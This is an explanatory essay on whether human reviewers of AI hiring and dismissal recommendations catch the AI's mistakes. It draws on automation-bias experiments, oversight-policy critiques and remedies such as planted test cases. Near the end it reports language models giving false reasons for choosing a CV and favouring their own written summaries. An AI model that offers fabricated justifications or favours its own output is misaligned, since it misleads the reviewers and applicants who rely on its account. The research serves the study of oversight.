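Early headlines about the Three Mile Island accident blamed human error. The operators took most of the blame, although managers had ignored filters that kept clogging and designers had left out an indicator the operators needed. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

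A reviewer who fears blame may look harder if she has the time and the information. Otherwise, fear is more likely to change what she writes in the file than what she notices. Agreeing with the software is also usually safer for her. An override needs an explanation and may annoy whoever bought the software, and if she spares a worker who then turns out badly, everyone will know it was her decision.

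Elish's cases, in which the nearest human is blamed, seem to conflict with Zuiderveen Borgesius's observation that following the computer can reduce a decision-maker's responsibility. Both can be right at different times, since agreeing with the computer is safe for a manager until there is a scandal and investigators find the manager's name on the approval. In the Andon Market dismissal, the press instead attributed to the machine a decision that people had largely made. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how often the nearest human gets the blame.

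The effort of disagreeing also reduces the first factor. Suppose an override takes the manager 40 minutes of forms and arguments instead of 10, while she would still lose an hour to a missed error. The threshold in Lijo's formula then rises to 25%, and she won't look for errors she would rather not report.

### Mistakes that nobody sees again

People learn to judge cases by finding out how their judgements turned out. Bainbridge noted that operators acquire this sort of knowledge only through use and feedback, and that the automated plants of her day still relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

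A company that uses software to rank job applicants sees how the people it hired perform, but it never sees how a rejected applicant would have done. It could find out only by hiring a few people whom the software ranked low, and few managers would volunteer to do that.

A manager who reviews dismissals gets lopsided feedback. She sees a worker she wrongly kept continue to perform poorly, but she no longer sees the work of someone who was wrongly dismissed. She therefore learns of her mistaken overrides but of hardly any dismissals she should have overridden, and could sensibly respond by overriding less.

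### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments have nevertheless made human review a standard safeguard. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. By Elish's argument, the official who can't stop an error will also take the blame for it.

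Green wants to put the main burden on institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system.

The worked example gives this some support. If better testing halved the managers' 50 mistakes to 25, the same managers would leave 19 uncorrected. Doubling the share they catch would leave 26 of the original 50 uncorrected.

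Approval in advance, however, can't reveal that one particular worker was training new starters in March, so somebody still has to look at individual cases. Public approval also suits a benefits agency better than a private warehouse, which answers to no electorate. And the finding that people oversee algorithms badly depends on the conditions they work under. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software development, lists conditions under which a human in the workflow is of little use: the person sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or lacks the authority to stop it. An employer can change all of these, and Green's demand for evidence would give it a reason to do so.

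### Seven arrangements compared

Employers and agencies can choose among several arrangements, which act on different parts of the chain. The table applies them to the 1,000 invented dismissals, using assumptions that are also invented. Each row after the first adds one arrangement to ordinary sign-off. The last column counts unjust dismissals but not undeserved reprieves.

| Arrangement | What it changes | Assumption | Mistakes left, of 50 |
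|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off alone | Nothing takes effect until a manager acts | The managers described above | 38 |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Examination | Managers examine every case | 26 |
| Second reviewer | A second chance at every step | Independent of the first; either can cancel | 29 |
| Planted wrong cases | Vigilance, and knowledge of the catch rate | No effect on vigilance yet | 38 |
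| Sampling afterwards | Examination, for a few cases | Auditors find every mistake in a 5% sample | 36 |
| Appeal | Information | A third of those wrongly dismissed appeal, and 60% of them win | 30 |
| Guaranteed pay | The harm from each mistake | Six weeks' pay after dismissal | 38, with less harm |

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's. This makes it impossible to approve a case unread, and it may also help the manager see errors, because she doesn't start from the AI's conclusion. The company saves little of her time, because she still does the whole job herself. At a quarter of an hour each, reviewing 1,000 dismissals a year takes 250 hours, or about six working weeks, which is not much time for decisions about a thousand people's livelihoods. Darapaneni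 and colleagues would also require reviewers to give reasons for agreeing with the AI, and would audit a sample of the agreements. Agreeing then takes some effort too, which should help with the third factor.

A second reviewer helps less than the table suggests if both reviewers look at the same screen under the same pressure, because they will tend to miss the same mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals. The company also needs a rule for when the reviewers disagree. If either reviewer can cancel a dismissal, the number wrongly cancelled rises from 19 to about 38. If both must agree, almost no dismissals are wrongly cancelled, but the pair stops only 3 of the 50 unjust ones.

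The most direct way to measure the chain is to plant known-bad outputs in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as Reid and colleagues recommend. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. That risk is smaller here, because managers who know that some files are tests have no reason to think worse of the software, and in Lijo's model a little too much distrust does little harm anyway. The practical problems are more serious. If managers catch 5 of 20 planted cases, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and the company must make sure that approving a test file doesn't dismiss anyone.

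Reid and colleagues also propose a maximum caseload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system has to slow down or the organisation has to add reviewers. They would also shorten the queue by letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, though dismissals would still go to a reviewer. Both measures directly address the 72 seconds. Reid and colleagues would also reserve a share of decisions for people alone, so that reviewers keep their skills.

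Checking a sample afterwards corrects very few cases directly and is more useful for finding mistakes with a common cause. A 5% sample of the dismissals has about an 85% chance of containing at least one of the 38 mistakes. If a reviewer traces that mistake to the software logging training as idle time at every site, the company can reopen all similar cases. If the mistakes have nothing in common, the other 36 or so people stay dismissed.

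An appeal adds the worker's own account, but only if he knows to ask for one. The person who hears it may also work for the same company and face the same consequences for disagreeing.

Guaranteed pay limits the harm from wrong dismissals without catching any of them. Suppose a dismissed worker needs eight weeks to find another job. The 38 people whom the managers fail to protect lose 304 weeks' pay between them, and a six-week guarantee cuts this to 76. Even with no reviewers, the 50 wrongly dismissed workers would lose only 100 weeks' pay between them under the guarantee. But the company has to pay everyone it dismisses. That takes more than 5,800 weeks' pay, including 228 for people it should have kept. The guarantee also doesn't give anyone their job back.

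### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can also start with full review and relax it as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Only the first 100 patients have a human in the loop, because from the 101st onwards the AI issues prescriptions alone and a physician may find a mistake only afterwards.

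If reviewers check k cases in such a trial period and find no errors, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/k. Lijo uses the rule to calculate that his ideal checker would need 352 clean cases in a row before she could stop checking. For Utah, assuming one prescription per patient, 100 clean cases would put the error rate below 3%, and 500 below 0.6%. But the rule assumes that the physician notices every error. If physicians caught only 24% of them, as the managers in the example did, 500 apparently clean cases would be compatible with an error rate of 2.5%.

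Acne cream is a good candidate for this approach. A patient whose skin burns will probably complain, and a doctor can change the prescription. Darapaneni and colleagues would let an AI take reversible actions alone, within limits, and have people review irreversible ones first. They add that reversibility depends on effects in the world as well as in the database, since a refund has still reached someone even if it is later reversed. By that standard, most dismissals are irreversible, even though the company can restore a payroll record in seconds. Rejections of job applicants are irreversible too, and the applicants rarely have anything definite to complain about. An employer that relaxed its hiring reviews on Utah's schedule could reach the 500th applicant without a complaint and still not know whether it had turned away the right people.

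## Laboratory experiments: people deciding with an AI recommendation in front of them

In the worked example, the warehouse managers noticed 60% of the mistakes they examined, a figure chosen for illustration. Experimenters can measure such rates by deciding in advance which recommendations are wrong or biased, showing them to some people and not to others, and comparing the choices. Researchers seldom get to do this inside a company. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the first experiment below, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible".

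A reviewer protects people only if she follows good recommendations more often than bad ones. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation doesn't do this, and neither does one who overrules the AI at random half the time.

### Biased advice about equal candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited people in the United States online and had them screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to usher. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers signalled race or ethnicity through men's names and memberships of student and heritage groups. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check. A separate panel had rated the work histories,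 and the researchers used the four most similar ones for each occupation.

Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three, which came in random order, a simulated AI recommended candidates. It was neutral in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. The moderately biased AI either preferred White candidates at the same rate as three real language models had in a screening test, or reversed that preference. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

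Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often two of the three were White.

| The AI's advice | Well-paid jobs: AI favoured White candidates | Well-paid jobs: people did | Low-paid jobs: AI favoured White candidates | Low-paid jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
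| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Their choices were measurably less biased than the AI's only when the bias was severe, by 9 to 15 percentage points. The University of Washington takes this to mean that even people who can recognise the bias aren't aware enough of it to counteract it. But the 90% figure also fits a simpler explanation, that four in five people copied the AI and the rest chose at random.

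The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants who took the AI's two names and added a third did not choose worse candidates as a result. In any one round the advice was a reasonable way to break a tie, and the discrimination became visible only over many rounds. This is still bad for applicants, because a recruiter with hundreds of similar CVs has many near-ties to break and couldn't tell from any single file that she was breaking them by race.

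The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. They discarded another 429 because of an error in how often the simulated AI had recommended each group, which left 1,526 rounds from 528 people. In the remaining rounds, participants had avoided the unqualified candidate either by reading the CVs closely enough or by luck.

Previous hiring experience made no measurable difference, and a low opinion of the AI didn't reliably reduce its influence. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates for well-paid jobs when a severely biased AI favoured non-White candidates. Among participants who said the recommendations had been unimportant to them, choices shifted by only 4% on average when the severe bias matched a common stereotype, but by 49.3% when it ran against one. These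 subgroup results are exploratory, but they suggest that a reviewer's claim not to rely on the software is weak evidence that she doesn't.

### Professionals who overruled the AI and missed its bias

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. The participants received recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

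Gaudeul and colleagues reported that the overseers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, and that it made no difference whether the AI was biased. Someone choosing between two candidates without looking at the advice would agree with it about half the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the same Commission service, wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

The reviewers did not stop the generic AI's discrimination, because they were as ready to overrule the fair AI as the generic one. An auditor who saw only the log would find an override rate of 45% and might wrongly conclude that the bank's oversight was working. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias, and the reviewers' own preferences continued to affect their choices. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and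 may even perpetuate it.

Reviewers may also be selective in the wrong way. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe an early example from Green and Chen, who in 2019 asked people to assess defendants with the help of an algorithm. The participants followed it more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a White one as low risk. (This is the same Green who later criticised policies that rely on human oversight.)

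The American and European experiments suggest different remedies. Wilson's participants showed no racial preference without AI and copied whatever bias the AI had, so an employer with similar reviewers should worry mainly about the software. The European professionals had their own biases and took little notice of the AI's advice, so better software could correct only part of the problem. An employer can't know which kind of reviewer it has without testing its own staff.

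### Telling good advice from bad

An experiment needs cases with known right answers to measure whether people can tell good recommendations from bad ones. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) used short biographies of real people. Online participants saw eight at a time and had to pick out, for example, the four surgeons in a group that also included four other physicians. Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a simple word-counting model, a neural network or a program that guessed at random. The data date from 2019 and the models are long obsolete, but the evidence about how people behaved is less dated.

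People working alone identified 52% to 61% of the right candidates, depending on the occupation. The two trained models alone identified 78% to 89%. People with a trained model's advice identified 61% to 75%, so the advice helped, but they would have done better by accepting all of it.

They therefore rejected a good deal of correct advice. They also accepted 70% to 81% of the simple model's mistakes and 50% to 66% of the neural network's. The published accuracy figures imply that, with the simple model's advice on surgeons, they followed about 86% of correct recommendations and 81% of wrong ones. With the neural network's advice on professors, they followed about 74% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, so they were much better at telling the two apart.

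The two models also had opposite effects on gender bias. People working alone were 9 percentage points better at recognising female paralegals than male ones. The neural network's advice reduced this gap to 3 points, while the simple model's advice widened it to 15. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier research disagreed about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. Both happened in this experiment, where only the model behind the recommendations differed.

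Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that people reviewing estimates were slightly less likely to change the least accurate ones. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted the percentile that American high school pupils had scored in a maths test. Each pupil's profile listed nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject. Before every five profiles, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had matched the two sources so that their estimates never differed by more than two percentiles. In one group the estimate counted as the participant's answer, while in the other the participant could change it first.

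The people who could change the estimates did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply rubber-stamping them. On average their changes made the answers less accurate. Their final answers were off by 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that had to accept the estimates. They changed only 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 percentiles out, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they changed a badly wrong estimate, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. They were also more confident in their answers than the people who had to accept the estimates.

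Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". The monitors did fail, but they saw only the same nine facts as the model, so however careful they were, they could not have identified a pupil who did far better than those facts suggested. They had no equivalent of the warehouse manager's roster to consult. The harm was also small, at 0.6 of a percentile, or about 3% of the average error.

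Comparing the model with human advisers shows how much of the effect comes from the machine. People were equally likely to change an estimate from either source. When they changed one, they moved the model's by 10.5 percentiles and the human's by 11.4. Much of the apparent deference to a computer may therefore be deference to any number already filled in.

### Better software, less careful recruiters

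The theory predicts that a rational reviewer may stop checking software that is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this idea and then tested it on 181 professional recruiters.

In the model, as in Lijo's, checking is worthwhile only above a certain risk of error. A recruiter who examines a candidate always decides correctly, and otherwise she follows the AI. Suppose the threshold is 10%. If the AI's signal leaves a 20% chance of error, she examines the candidate and gets the decision right. If it leaves an 8% chance, she accepts the AI's answer, and 8% of those decisions are wrong. A more accurate AI can therefore lead to worse decisions. She makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she always checks, or with a perfect one, because she never needs to.

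The assumption that she never errs when she tries is generous. If her own checks sometimes fail, as Dell'Acqua acknowledges, her results with a useless AI are no longer perfect, but accuracy can still dip as the AI improves.

Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, for a total of nearly 8,000 reviews. The applications came from OECD data on people whose mathematical skills had been measured, and the recruiters had to judge mathematical ability alone, so every decision could be checked against the measurements. Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had.

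Recruiters with the weaker AI judged the applications more accurately than those with the better one. They spent more time on each application, put in more effort and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. They also improved as they went along.

These results came mainly from experienced recruiters. Their experience helped them improve on weak advice, but with the perfect AI they did worse than inexperienced colleagues because they trusted their own judgement over recommendations that were always right. An employer that has its most senior people review the AI's recommendations would benefit most from their experience when the software is mediocre.

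Dell'Acqua suggests that organisations may sometimes do best with a less accurate AI. That is hard to recommend for dismissals, because a worker wrongly selected by the weaker software would depend on the manager to notice the mistake. A less drastic conclusion is that a company can't tell how good its final decisions are from how accurate its software is. The experiment is well known but has had less scrutiny than readers might expect, since Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute still lists it as a working paper.

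### Which remedies helped

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is mixed. In another experiment from 2019, Green and Chen had people predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's prediction first or not at all. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar result in 2021 with a task about carbohydrates in meals. People who had to answer first followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it.

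Agudo and colleagues, who describe both studies, then tested the idea on a process modelled on Spanish prison software. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI also rated each case, and its rating in the last one contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first.

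The advantage of judging first shrank once people saw the AI's mistaken rating. Among those who had judged first, the share with the right answer fell from 66% to 43% when they had to confirm or modify that rating. In the other group, 34% were right at the same step, and the difference between 43% and 34% could easily be chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. At the confirm-or-modify step, 31% of those who judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

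In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first ended up with the AI's wrong rating, while 32 settled on "medium". They gave the AI's opinion some weight, as they would a colleague's, and compromised. A manager who has to approve or refuse a dismissal can't choose a middle option, so it is unclear what these people would have decided in that position.

Both groups read the statements before doing anything else, so the experiment doesn't test whether deciding first makes a busy manager open the file, which might be its main benefit. The experiment does suggest that an employer should keep the first judgement on record and not let the reviewer quietly revise it. Agudo and colleagues propose that the AI give the second opinion and that another person settle any disagreement, which takes extra staff time only in the disputed cases.

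Explanations have worked less well. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when they received an explanation of the algorithm and used it over several rounds. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could neither identify nor improve incorrect recommendations. The two accounts may well describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two failures.

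An explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. Peng and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their results, because participants accepted the simple model's mistakes most often, and its reasoning is easier to follow. But participants saw only the model's recommendations, not its reasons, so this remains a guess. According to Wilson and colleagues' review of other work, explanations help more when the task is difficult, and their effect often depends on the type of explanation.

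A general warning that the system makes mistakes seems to do little by itself. Sele and Chugunova told everyone that the estimates were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, but people still corrected the wrong ones, since the warning gave them no way to tell which to distrust. Knowing that one's own AI is weak may be more useful. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew this and worked harder, but the weaker AI also made more mistakes for them to find, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 people chose between candidates with German or Turkish backgrounds. Those who noticed that the AI was biased relied on it less.

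The same uncertainty affects training. Dell'Acqua's recruiters learned to work with a weak AI, while the participants described in The Parliament Magazine did not learn to ignore a poor one, perhaps because the recruiters knew the job well enough to recognise a bad recommendation. People who can't do this need someone to tell them afterwards which recommendations were wrong. Sele and Chugunova gave no such feedback because reviewers in real organisations seldom get it quickly. An employer could provide it by planting known errors among real cases and telling reviewers which ones they missed, rather than only counting them.

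Wilson and colleagues tried a remedy that takes about five minutes, an implicit association test. People sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times show how strongly they associate race with social status. Many employers already use such tests in bias training. Half the participants took the test before choosing candidates and the other half afterwards. Taking it first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs by about 13% and lowered the preference for Asian candidates for low-paid jobs by about as much.

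The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was. The shift was also modest compared with the AI's influence, which moved choices for well-paid jobs by about 40 percentage points when the bias was severe. The test moved people away from stereotypes rather than making them resist the AI, so if the software had already favoured Black candidates for well-paid jobs, the test would have added to its bias.

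Accountability is the least tested of these remedies. Sele and Chugunova gave people a reason to try by paying up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, but they paid both groups alike. Their participants, like Wilson's and Agudo's, never had to defend a decision to a superior or to the person affected, so these experiments can't show whether fear of blame makes reviewers check recommendations more carefully or just agree with them more often.

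### From four rounds to a working year

The experiments do show that AI recommendations change people's decisions. When managers in an office approve 97% of an AI's recommendations, the software may be persuading them, or both may be reading the same evidence correctly. Wilson and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by holding the candidates constant and assigning the direction of the AI's bias at random. For well-paid jobs, participants preferred White candidates 90% of the time when the severely biased AI favoured them and 9% of the time when it favoured the other candidates.

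The effect could be larger or smaller at work than in these experiments. Wilson's participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, made four decisions and never met anyone they had turned down. Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw 44 applications, about as many as a reviewer with 400 cases a day gets through in an hour. A full day of reviewing might tire people and make them follow the AI more, though real consequences and knowledge of the people affected might make them follow it less.

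In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university to test whether an algorithm's score influenced admissions decisions in the 2021–22 cycle. They built two similarly accurate models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

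The study shows that people with enough other information, and a habit of using it, can see an algorithm's score without being led by it. It doesn't refute the laboratory results, though. Every application came with a score, so the study can't show what the officers would have done without one, and the score was never a recommendation to admit or reject. The officers also had essays, references and the university's priorities to consider, and the university had told them to use the score only as a rough signal.

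The recommendations in most of these experiments were also very plain. Agudo's participants saw the words "high" or "low", and Peng's saw the name of an occupation. An AI agent such as Luna argues for its recommendation in writing and can answer questions about it, which could help people notice a wrong recommendation or make them more likely to accept it. A recruiter making a first pass through a pile of CVs, with a minute for each, is in much the same position as Wilson's participants, except that she repeats the task daily.

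## Field experiments and model tests: does the human's final say improve the decision?

Most people in the laboratory experiments saw the same facts as the AI, so they had little to add. A manager may have interviewed the applicant or know the team he would join. But her final say improves decisions only if she is right more often than the software in the cases where she overrules it.

A manager with good judgement can still make decisions worse by overruling the software. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software judges 90% of applicants correctly, the manager judges 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 applicants in every 100. She will be right about 8 of these and the software about 18. If she always follows her own judgement, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Her overrides improve accuracy only if more of them are right than wrong. For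 example, overruling the software in 3 of the 8 cases and 1 of the 18 would raise accuracy to 92%. To do that, she needs some way to tell when she is right and the software is wrong, such as knowing a fact that is missing from its data.

### Overruling a score

Fifteen firms introduced a job test that produced hiring recommendations for low-skilled service work, but left the final choice to managers. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 15% longer, and that among managers with similar applicant pools, those who seemed to go against the recommendations more often made worse hires on average. The data covered some 300,000 hires, according to *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, an article on ERE, a trade site for recruiters.

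Managers who often overruled the hiring test made worse hires than other managers, which we would not expect if they overruled it only when they knew better. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign which managers would overrule the test. A manager can also appear to have overruled it when she offered the job to the top scorer, who turned it down. If good applicants often decline offers at her branch, she would appear to overrule the test more often and would make worse hires, even if she always followed it. Comparing similar applicant pools reduces this problem but may not remove it. The result is also an average, so it doesn't rule out that a few managers overruled the test only rarely and made better hires by doing so.

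In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) controlled what the human decision-makers saw. They advertised a real web developer job in the United States. Applicants typed answers to five interview questions, and commercial AI software gave each applicant a score out of 100. Then 507 people who worked in technology, most of them with hiring experience, each rated four applicants, knowing that their ratings would help decide who got the job. One group saw the answers, a short profile and the applicant's first name. Another also saw the AI's score. A third saw neither the score nor the name.

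Evaluators who saw names but no AI score gave men 74.5 points on average and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when names were hidden. When evaluators saw both names and AI scores, the gap was 1.1 points, small enough to be chance. The AI score narrowed the gap most among evaluators who thought men were better at web development. They rated women 5.6 points lower than men without the score and 0.6 points lower with it.

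The evidence that the score itself closed the gap is weaker than it appears from these figures. When Avery and colleagues directly compared the average gaps with and without AI scores, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.22). The difference was clearer near the top of the ratings, where shortlists come from. At the 90th percentile, it was 6.6 points.

Only 8% of the evaluators' ratings were within five points of the AI's score, so they weren't simply copying it. But they were 6 percentage points more likely to go below the AI's score for a woman than for a man, so their departures from the score slightly disadvantaged women, even though the score itself helped women. Avery and colleagues also simulated a shortlist based on the AI's scores alone. Between the 75th and 90th percentiles, this shortlist had about the same share of women as one based on human ratings informed by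 those scores. Below the 75th percentile, human involvement raised the share of women.

These results don't show who would have been the best web developer. The AI's scores were nearly equal for men and women, which made them a useful corrective in this case. Avery and colleagues estimate that the software would have to be substantially biased against women before hiring with it produced less diversity than hiring without AI. They assume evaluators would give a biased score as much weight as a fair one, which is roughly what people did with moderately biased advice in the laboratory.

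### Protection from an arbitrary score

The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues tested a narrower benefit of the human decision. Officers were randomly shown scores from one of two models. The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, by an average of about two points out of ten. If the university had admitted people by score alone, the outcome for many of these applicants would have depended on which of two equally defensible models it happened to install.

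Officers admitted 4.4% of these applicants when the higher score was displayed and 4.0% when the lower one was. The difference could be due to chance. It is small in absolute terms, but so was every applicant's chance of admission. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a gain of one percentage point, which would raise a typical applicant's chances by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues fairly describe this as "little evidence" that the score swayed decisions, though it does not establish that the score had no effect.

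They also point out that the officers may have ignored the scores, or used them but discounted small differences. Either response would protect applicants from an arbitrary number, but wouldn't show that the officers chose well. The experiment couldn't test that, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a selective university should admit. The models had learned to predict the university's own past decisions, so an officer who admitted someone with a low score might have been correcting a past mistake or making a new one.

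### When the AI asks the questions

An AI can also gather the information a person uses to decide. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions on hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports 70,884 applications for 48 postings. After an initial screening, applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with an AI voice agent called Anna, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

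AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%, according to the abstract quoted in *AI-led job interviews* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. All three figures are based on shares of all applicants, not just those hired. Since job starts and retention rose by similar amounts, the recruiters hired more people, and those who started were about as likely as before to stay at least 30 days.

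This result favors AI interviewers, but it is little evidence of the value of the recruiters' final say, because the AI didn't make the decision in any group. It does show that the quality of a human decision depends on the information the person receives. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI agents as a technology for collecting information, and Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that the agents were better than human interviewers at detecting signals relevant to hiring.

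Some of the gain might also come from recruiters paying closer attention. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as those from human interviews. If the extra time made them more careful, an employer who introduced AI interviews but cut review time to save money might lose part of the benefit. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, though nearly four in five of the applicants who could choose picked the AI.

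Applicants also react to being told who will judge them. In the web developer experiment, Avery and colleagues invited 726 interested people to complete the interview questions, telling some that AI would evaluate their answers and others that a hiring team would. About 69% of women finished when told AI would evaluate them, compared with 52% when told a hiring team would. Men's completion rate was about 48% with the AI and 60% with the hiring team. Women made up 29% of finished applications with the AI and 22% with the hiring team, though that difference could be due to chance.

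In a separate survey of American technology workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI. Employers who promise that people will assess every application probably mean to reassure applicants, but the promise seems to have worried some women. The experiment didn't test the more common promise, that AI scores the application and a person decides.

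### Language models judging alone

How much a reviewer can add also depends on how good the AI is on its own. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on pairs of CVs with a known right answer, because one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one, two or three more. The models could decline to choose. The table shows how often six of them picked the better candidate, with ranges because two different models had written the test CVs.

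| Model | One extra qualification | Three extra qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

In most of the failures, including nine in ten of GPT-5's, the model chose neither candidate. If that proportion holds for the hardest pairs, GPT-5 chose the weaker candidate in only one or two of every 100. An employer could usefully pass the undecided pairs to a person, but many screening systems don't let the model abstain because the employer wants a complete ranking.

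The models scored lower on real CVs that people had posted on Reddit. GPT-5's average for software engineers fell from 94% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 97% to 92%. Real applicants also rarely differ as neatly as these pairs, since one may have the better degree and the other more experience. No recruiters judged the same pairs, so the test can't show whether a person would have done better.

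When two candidates were equally qualified, the right response was to decline to choose. GPT-5 did so in 98% of software engineering pairs but only 84% of nursing pairs. Some models that did choose gave false reasons, such as better formatting when the two CVs looked alike. A reviewer who sees only the chosen candidate's CV and that explanation cannot tell that the reason is false. Where awards or memberships revealed race and gender, the models on average chose White men less often than equally qualified candidates from the other groups (14% against 24%), the opposite of what several earlier studies of AI hiring tools found. When forced to choose, GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

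### Models that prefer their own writing

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models favour their own writing, a bias unrelated to who the applicant is. They used 2,245 real CVs written by people before language models were in common use. Each model wrote a new opening summary for each CV, based on the rest of it. The model then picked the stronger of the human summary and its own, without seeing the rest of the CV.

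After adjustment for writing quality, the larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, choosing its own summary about 91 times in 100. In the cases human raters also judged, three of the models tended to pick their own summary even when the raters had preferred the human one.

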